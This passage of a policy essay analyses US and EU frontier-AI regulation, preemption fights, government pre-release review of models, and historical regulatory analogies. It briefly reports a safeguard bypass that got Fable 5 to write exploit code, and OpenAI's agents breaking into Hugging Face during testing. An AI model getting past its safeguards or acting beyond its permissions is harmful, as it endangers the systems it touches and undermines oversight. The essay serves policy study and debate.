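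Few people can read the incident reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and the public can file them confidentially. Cal OES may share them with other officials, but they are exempt from California's public records law. It must publish anonymised totals each year, starting on 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders have little way to know how many incidents companies have reported, or whether OpenAI filed anything about Hugging Face.

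### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for the companies it covers. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

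The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The model's developer must assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out detailed ways to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show the European Commission that it complies in some other way.

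| Law | Developers with the main duties | Notable deadline or check | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
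| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Over 10^25 operations, whatever the revenue | Under the code, incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

Under the code, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. They send their full frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary, whereas California relies heavily on outside readers to notice a weak framework or a broken promise.

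The penalties differ far more than the duties. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, about 26 minutes of the same company's revenue, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation. Fines this small will not deter a company that expects to gain from hiding a problem, though a public lawsuit could do more damage to its reputation.

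### Ceilings and floors

Congress could build on these state laws by setting a floor, or replace them by setting a ceiling. If it required companies to report incidents within 72 hours, a state could still demand reports within 24 hours under a floor but could add nothing under a ceiling. Lawyers call both preemption, but most of the recent fight in Washington has been about ceilings.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium would have blocked state rules with no federal safety rules in their place. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. By November Republicans were promoting similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress left it out of that year's defence bill.

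President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states can resist both the lawsuits and the funding threat, so opponents of state regulation still want an act of Congress.

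In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have the federal government regulate frontier developers and, in exchange, bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as "federalized", a category that does not appear in the draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three laws.

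The draft drew criticism from both sides. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

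### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Each new proposal has limited the states less broadly and offered more federal oversight in return, but the latest limits have no end date.

| Proposal | What states could no longer regulate | For how long | Federal safety duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most matters specific to AI | Ten years | None |
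| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Development of AI models | Three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Disclosure, outside audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk | No end date | The same, plus minimum standards for frameworks and emergency orders |

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Every developer that passes 10^26 operations must publish reports on its models and report incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must submit to continuing assessment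 by a government-licensed body. Counting spending brings in well-funded laboratories that have little revenue, which California's $500 million revenue test leaves in its lower tier.

The bill is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum standards for frameworks, so a company could no longer satisfy the law with a weak one. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continues. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it has happened. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. Loss of control counts by itself, so OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the law.

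State attorneys general could request the reports and sue companies under the federal law, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, praised the narrower preemption and the auditing rules in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

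The text of U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three further problems:

- **Timing.** The clause that overrides state law has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The government would have up to 180 days to set up its system for incident reports. For months, the states' rules could be unenforceable before the federal ones were working.
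- **Smaller developers.** The federal duties apply above 10^26 operations, but the preemption protects anyone who builds an AI model. No state could require safety disclosures from a developer below the federal threshold. SB 53's own preamble warns that such developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new laws may then be necessary.
- **Thresholds.** The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if better algorithms let dangerous models slip under it.

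Congress could fix all three without giving up a national standard. It could, for example, keep each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

The bill has moved slowly. Representative Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, wanted a committee to debate and amend it in September, Kelley reported. By early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only its introduction and referral to two committees. On 16 September Trahan, Obernolte and eight other members wrote to House leaders urging them to act on AI "before true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the bill will die if it has not passed. The new Democratic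 majority will then have to decide how much preemption, if any, to trade for Republican votes and the president's signature.

### Is a patchwork of state laws a problem?

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Obernolte says companies need "clear rules of the road", and his Republican co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, wants to spare start-ups unnecessary paperwork (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

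The argument against a patchwork of state laws is strongest for rules about how companies train models. A developer cannot sensibly train a separate frontier model for each state, the way an insurer can sell different policies in each. A California ban on a training method would in effect apply to the whole country, and voters elsewhere would have no say. Two states could also make demands that no single model can meet. Federal agencies have classified information about foreign rivals and weapons that state officials usually lack.

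Disclosure rules rarely conflict in this way. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's ordinary one. California accepts safety information published inside a larger document, so one report can serve several states. The laws also apply to only a handful of companies, and their heaviest duties fall on firms with more than $500 million in revenue, so Franklin's start-ups are already mostly exempt. Audits could cause more trouble if each state required its own auditor and method.

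Under California's SB 53, the state's emergency office may recognise a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a company can then follow the federal rule instead. The law also prevents California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, which suggests that the legislature saw some value in uniformity when it set the standard itself.

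The case for a ceiling on state disclosure rules is therefore mainly political, because some Republicans and companies may accept federal duties only in exchange for one. That trade could still be good, since the FRONTIER Act would cover incidents that SB 53 misses and would apply in all 50 states, but not if the federal agency later neglected its job and states could no longer pass their own rules.

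### How California's data-breach law spread

States have led before while the federal government held back. In July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, its policy for the commercial internet. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. Where government had to act, the rules should be minimal, predictable and simple. The administration preferred industry self-regulation on privacy.

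In April 2002 intruders broke into a California state database holding payroll information on about 265,000 public employees, who did not learn of it for weeks. The legislature passed a breach-notification law that year. From July 2003, the law required businesses and state agencies to tell Californians if someone had acquired their unencrypted personal information, but it did not specify how companies should secure their computers.

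The law had its greatest influence through one case. In February 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. People in other states asked whether they were affected, and ChoicePoint notified about 110,000 more. Many states then copied the law, and Alabama, the last of the 50, did so in 2018. Congress debated a general national law several times without passing one.

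Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared states before and after they adopted such laws and found a modest effect, with identity theft from data breaches falling by about 6 percent on average. The American internet industry grew enormously even though companies had to comply with dozens of slightly different laws.

SB 53 may not spread as easily. Breach letters went to victims, who could complain to newspapers and legislators. AI incident reports go into a confidential government file, so a shocking one may never have the effect ChoicePoint's letters had. New York and Illinois have already followed California, but other states would have more reason to join them if California published individual reports with sensitive details removed.

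Congress sometimes overrode state laws in those years. In 2003 California banned most commercial email that people had not agreed to receive. Before the ban took effect, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which overrode most of the ban and let companies send such messages until a recipient opted out. The breach law survived largely because Congress never agreed on a replacement.

### California's vehicle-emission waiver

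Vehicle emissions are one case in which Congress wrote state leadership into federal law. California set its own exhaust standards in the 1960s, and carmakers feared having to build different cars for different states. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles, but California, the only state that could qualify for an exception, could set stricter standards with a federal waiver. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly.

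Carmakers therefore faced at most two sets of standards, no matter how many states wanted stricter rules. Federal officials granted California more than 100 waivers over the following decades, and more than a dozen states adopted at least some of its standards.

The arrangement depended on the federal government's consent. In 2025 Congress cancelled three waivers, including one for California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. It used the Congressional Review Act, which allows Congress to overturn recent agency rules by simple majority. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had concluded that the act did not apply to waivers, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed. The Senate went ahead by 51 votes to 44. President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June, and California and ten other states sued the same day. The act also bars agencies from later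 issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress authorises it, so a future president could not simply restore the waivers.

A similar exception could improve the FRONTIER Act. Congress could let one state set stricter disclosure rules and let others copy them word for word. Developers would then face at most two rulebooks, and a state could still respond if federal officials ignored a new danger. Congress could make the exception harder to cancel than California's waivers by writing it into the statute, without requiring an agency's approval. Removing it would then take an ordinary law, which would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

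## Government review before release and the power to stop a model

Under a disclosure law, a company can release a dangerous model as long as it publishes the required documents. A government that wants more control can examine models before the public can use them (pre-release review), block a release, or order a company to withdraw a model. In 2026 the United States began doing all three, although Congress had passed no law for the purpose.

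### From Mythos to an unpublished framework

Federal testing of new models began as a voluntary arrangement. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have given the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to models before release, according to the James Madison Institute.

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model capable of hacking, led some officials to want more oversight in April 2026. The company shared the model only with selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. By May the White House was reportedly considering formal approval of new models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that an early draft of an executive order allowed 90 days for review, and that President Trump rejected it over concerns about innovation. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the review period fell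 to 30 days.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could ask the National Security Agency (NSA) whether a model's cyber abilities made it a "covered frontier model". If the model qualified, its developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

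Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model. Many press reports instead described it as a 30-day review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners can have the model before the public does.

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June, before the framework existed. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. It released Fable 5, built on the same underlying model, to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

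Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on the company's own staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order gave no details of the security concern behind it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

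The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Given these prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that all eight other models the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders must rely mainly on the company's account of how serious the problem was.

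Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

As OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which called this the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had to approve each of the roughly 20 partners. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

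In early August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework but would not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry did not know which models it covered. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (2026).

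### Voluntary review or licensing?

Under de facto licensing, developers need the government's consent to release a model even though no law requires it. Critics with very different politics think the United States now has such a system. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, from a free-market think tank, described the Fable directive as exactly the preclearance that the June order had disclaimed.

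*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, warned that a president could favour one developer over another, demand changes to what a model says about politics, or name one party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other's. The think tank accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with safeguards. The free-market critics are warier of any licence, but both camps object to a power with no published standard.

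A request amounts to a licence if refusing it brings a penalty. The Fable directive showed companies what a penalty could look like. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. The OpenAI case is less clear because the company had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the government since before the directive, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. Still, OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default".

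Anthropic had a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February after the company refused to loosen limits on military use of its models. The administration's allies deny that the dispute influenced the export controls. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can check whether officials would have treated another company the same way.

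The government's best argument is that a hearing takes weeks, and a foreign intelligence service that had learned how to get past Fable 5's safeguards could have used the model in that time. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes the conservative course as stopping access first and settling the technical merits later. The restrictions were also short, lasting 18 days for Fable 5 and 12 for GPT-5.6. A person familiar with the OpenAI talks told Axios that officials had acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, not because they wanted stricter control in general. Some secrecy is also defensible, because a published test would show attackers which abilities matter most and let developers train a model to score just below the line.

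The need for speed justifies acting before a hearing, but not skipping it. Officials gave Anthropic only verbal evidence at first. They could have sent it the Amazon report that day and asked CAISI to compare Fable 5 with models already on the market. If Anthropic's results are right, that comparison would have shown within days that the bypass gave attackers little they did not already have.

### What American law allows

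An agency can use only the powers that Congress has given it. Commerce relied on two grounds in export-control law, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence for a product that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. The department has often sent such "is-informed" letters to chip exporters about particular customers. A letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

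Commerce also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, although it had told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors did not think Commerce already had it.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, has sued to overturn the directive. The 2018 statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Because the controls ended within three weeks, the courts may never rule on whether they were legal.

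A general licensing rule would face a higher barrier. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress before an agency decides something of vast economic and political importance. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permit system without a plausible basis in statute. The president therefore probably did not have the power that the June order disclaimed.

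Even an act of Congress would have to respect freedom of speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption code. Courts in California sided with him, largely because programmers read source code to exchange ideas. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights, which are machine instructions that no person reads. The question remains open, and in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing law without waiting for an answer.

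Courts have already worked out what those protections might be. A rule that stops speech before it happens is a "prior restraint". Judges normally presume it unconstitutional, but they allow some licensing schemes with strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short fixed time, go to court promptly if they wanted to ban a film, and carry the burden of proof.

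Mark and Scher think approval rules for AI could survive in court, but that slow procedure is a bigger obstacle. A federal agency often takes years to write a rule, and by then the models the rule was meant to cover may be obsolete. Congress would need to let the agency change its tests quickly, while setting out the company's rights and the limits of the agency's power in the statute.

### China's approval of public models

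China shows that a government can put development first and still require approval before release. Under its generative AI rules, which took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public a service able to shape public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules do not describe this as a licence, but in practice a company cannot launch a chatbot for the Chinese public until the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, accepts its registration.

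A company first tests its own model and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with information on training data and lists of blocked keywords. Provincial and national officials then review the file and may question the model themselves. To pass under a 2024 technical standard, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer. The second limit stops companies from passing by making a model refuse almost everything. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

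Chinese developers remained competitive under this system, so prior approval does not by itself wreck an AI industry. The rules exempt research and internal use, and a firm that builds on a registered model faces a lighter process. However, the assessment mainly covers political and social content, so the system is much weaker evidence that a government can reliably test for cyberattack skills or loss of control.

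China's approval process serves censorship, which the First Amendment would forbid in the United States. But Chinese companies, unlike American ones, can read the passing scores before they apply.

China's planned AI law, which officials have promised to speed up, could extend the approval process to cover other dangers. In 2023, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, drafted a model law that would have required permits only for AI work on a "negative list" and applied lighter rules to everything else. The government need not follow that draft, but it is a plausible compromise for leaders who fear both falling behind and losing control.

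### What drug approval cost and what it prevented

The United States has required approval for new drugs since 1938, the year after a medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The S. E. Massengill Company had dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, to make a sweet liquid, and had tested its flavour but not its toxicity. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", a word reserved for medicines containing alcohol.

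Congress then required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 the FDA's Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She repeatedly asked for more safety data, and each request restarted the 60 days. While she waited, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but only a small number in the United States, where the company had given out samples.

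The thalidomide scandal made the public demand action, which rescued a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had been struggling to pass, mostly to reduce drug prices. The 1962 law ended automatic approval and required "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, as well as proof of safety. The old safety rule had kept thalidomide off the American market, so the new effectiveness rule addressed a different problem.

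The economist Sam Peltzman published the classic criticism in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies introduced about 41 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, and blamed the law for the shortfall. He concluded that patients lost much more from missing drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones, and compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

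Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the count treated all drugs as equally valuable. An official review later found that about 30 percent of some 3,400 drug products approved between 1938 and 1962 were not effective, so many of the "lost" drugs may have been worth little. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where rules were looser, and found that research productivity fell in both countries but fell further in the United States. The law therefore probably reduced innovation, though by less than Peltzman thought.

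Those losses followed a rule that companies prove their drugs worked, and no serious AI proposal would make developers prove that a model is useful. The 1938 safety rule is a closer comparison, and drug companies introduced new products quickly under it. Lyons objects that a drug has fixed properties and a model does not. That is a good reason not to certify a model as safe in general, but officials can still test it for a specific dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network.

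Delay would be a bigger drawback for AI, however, because the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to the UN panel's figures. During a ten-month review, the FDA's usual target for an ordinary new drug, that length would double about one and a half to two and a half times. A 30-day review would take at most a quarter of the time needed for one doubling.

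By the 1980s, both patients and companies were complaining about slow drug approvals. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that fund more FDA reviewers, and in return the agency has accepted target dates for its decisions. The typical wait for an ordinary new drug fell from more than two years to a little over one. But reviewers also hurried to meet the targets. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn or need serious safety warnings later, although FDA officials disputed their data.

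### The parts of a lawful power to stop a model

In September 2026 three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). The draft would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws.

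| Part | US practice in 2026 | Senate draft in September | Drug law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A classified test of cyber abilities. For Fable 5, a report from another company | The most advanced models | Any new drug |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days of access, with no rule for late reviews | None made public | 180 days in the statute, with separate targets under the fee system |
| Standard of proof | None published | "Unsafe", with no public definition | The company must show that the drug is safe and works |
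| Who decides | The NSA designates models. Commerce and White House offices restricted releases | Under dispute | The FDA |
| Appeal | A lawsuit on narrow grounds | Federal court | A hearing, then a federal appeals court |
| Public record | Neither the framework nor the directive published | None made public | The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs |

A law should first say which models it covers and when. The June order covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might escape review. The order also leaves out open models, which is a bigger gap. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so a check before release matters most for open models. The administration may not want to burden American open developers while Chinese ones release freely. A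 high threshold for review could spare nearly all the American developers and still catch the most dangerous releases.

Review before release also misses models that a company is still testing or using internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own test, so a rule about public release could not have stopped them. The AI Kill Switch Act would help more in such a case because it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But an order would come too late for copies outside the company's control, and switching off a widely used model would cut off the hospitals, businesses and cyberdefenders that depend on it.

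The deadline should come with a rule for what happens when it passes. Under the voluntary system, a company can in theory release a model on day 31 even if testers have found a problem, but the company might face retaliation. A statute could allow release on that day unless officials issue a written order to block it. The thalidomide case is the strongest argument against such a rule, because Kelsey had no proof of birth defects and kept the drug off the market by delaying. Congress could allow one short extension when a company has withheld data or testers have found a specific danger. Officials would need enough staff to finish on time. The Brennan Center notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the bodies responsible for the order's testing process, has lost a third of its employees.

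The hardest choice is who bears the burden of proof. Drug law puts it on the company, but *Freedman* puts it on the government in speech cases, and no developer can prove that a general-purpose model will never cause harm. A workable compromise would require the company to prove that it ran the required tests and gave officials full access. To block a release, the government would then have to show that it would add substantially to a named danger.

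The word "add" matters because a model that gives attackers only what they can already get elsewhere does not make them more dangerous. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic suggests judging a safeguard bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. A company should not write the standard by which the government judges it, but these measures are a reasonable start. By Anthropic's account, the Fable bypass would have scored very low on the first measure.

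Several offices took part in the decisions of June 2026. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported a dispute between the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, over who should lead the administration's response. One named official should sign any order to block a model, so that a company knows whom to persuade and a court knows whose reasons to examine. The Senate negotiators also disagree about who should run the tests. That choice depends partly on whether reviewers can work independently of officials who promote AI.

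Emergency orders need a separate procedure. Since 1962 the health secretary has been able to suspend a drug immediately if it is an imminent hazard, but must then give the company a prompt hearing. The secretary first used this power in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. An AI law could copy this arrangement by letting officials stop a model for, say, ten days, after which they would have to persuade a judge to extend the ban. Under such a law, the government could have acted just as fast on 12 June, and Anthropic would have seen the evidence within days.

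A judge can examine classified evidence in private, but Congress and the public also need a record. In August, Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy in an unclassified document, with a classified annex if necessary, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The same format would work for each decision to block a model. Officials could publish the model's name, the kind of danger, the length of the ban and the reason for ending it, and put the test questions and exploit code in the annex. Even the published record of testing is now shrinking. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes reports that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

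## Keeping the regulator separate from the promoter

The officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations belong to an administration that wants American AI companies to win. CAISI's own mandate has the same tension, since it must both find dangers in AI models and help the companies that make them. The US government has combined those jobs before, in nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling, and each time it eventually separated them, with mixed results.

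### Why a dual mandate drifts toward promotion

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that companies often want regulation, because they can use it to keep competitors out. An agency with a duty to promote an industry is especially easy to capture, because its officials can favour companies and still be doing their job.

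Politicians tend to give a bigger budget to an agency that delivers something they can take credit for, such as a new power station or oil revenue, and nobody can take credit for an accident that never happened. The agency also needs the industry's data, and a company that feels badly treated can answer questions slowly and vaguely.

Officials may also favor companies they hope to work for, but the evidence is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later moved to private careers were often tougher, perhaps to show their skill.

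Under these pressures, splitting an agency can replace recklessness with excessive caution. Suppose a product would bring benefits worth $1 billion but might cause a disaster costing $50 billion. An agency that gave full weight to both would approve it if the chance of disaster was below 2 percent. Officials who get full credit for the benefits but only a quarter of the blame for a disaster would accept a risk of up to 8 percent. Officials who get all the blame and a quarter of the credit would refuse anything above 0.5 percent.

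### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also built the country's nuclear weapons, both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it.

Two years later a group of companies asked to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers warned that they lacked the information to be sure it would not endanger the public. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway and did not at first publish the warning. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

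The division that developed reactors also controlled the money for safety research, and its director preferred to spend it on a new type of reactor. Around 1970, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating core in the reactors utilities were already ordering. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the agency's cooling rules.

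In 1974, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons to another agency. Critics of nuclear power wanted an independent regulator, while the White House, after the 1973 oil embargo, wanted an agency that could concentrate on developing energy. A government that puts innovation first can have its own reasons to separate regulation from promotion.

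The NRC has five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The NRC was not responsible for promoting reactors, but it inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and many of their habits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

The problem reappeared in 2001, when NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, but the agency let it run for several more weeks. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

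Many people now accuse the NRC of the opposite fault. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing its first design for approval. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so a slow review costs the company more. If the agency rejects a safe reactor, people who keep breathing coal smoke as a result will not know that its decision was the reason.

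However, the NRC did not cause most of the industry's decline. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, as demand for electricity slowed and borrowing became expensive. The NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, but they began operating only in 2023 and 2024, at a cost of more than $30 billion. Most of the cost overrun came from construction.

Congress tried to make the NRC less cautious without making it a promoter. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and told the NRC to add to its mission statement that it should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump went further and ordered the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

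### The Federal Aviation Administration

In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the pilots barely managed to land. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was then responsible for promoting aviation as well as keeping it safe. Its staff drafted a compulsory order to fix the door, but its head instead accepted the manufacturer's promise to make the changes voluntarily. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish DC-10 near Paris, killing all 346 people on board.

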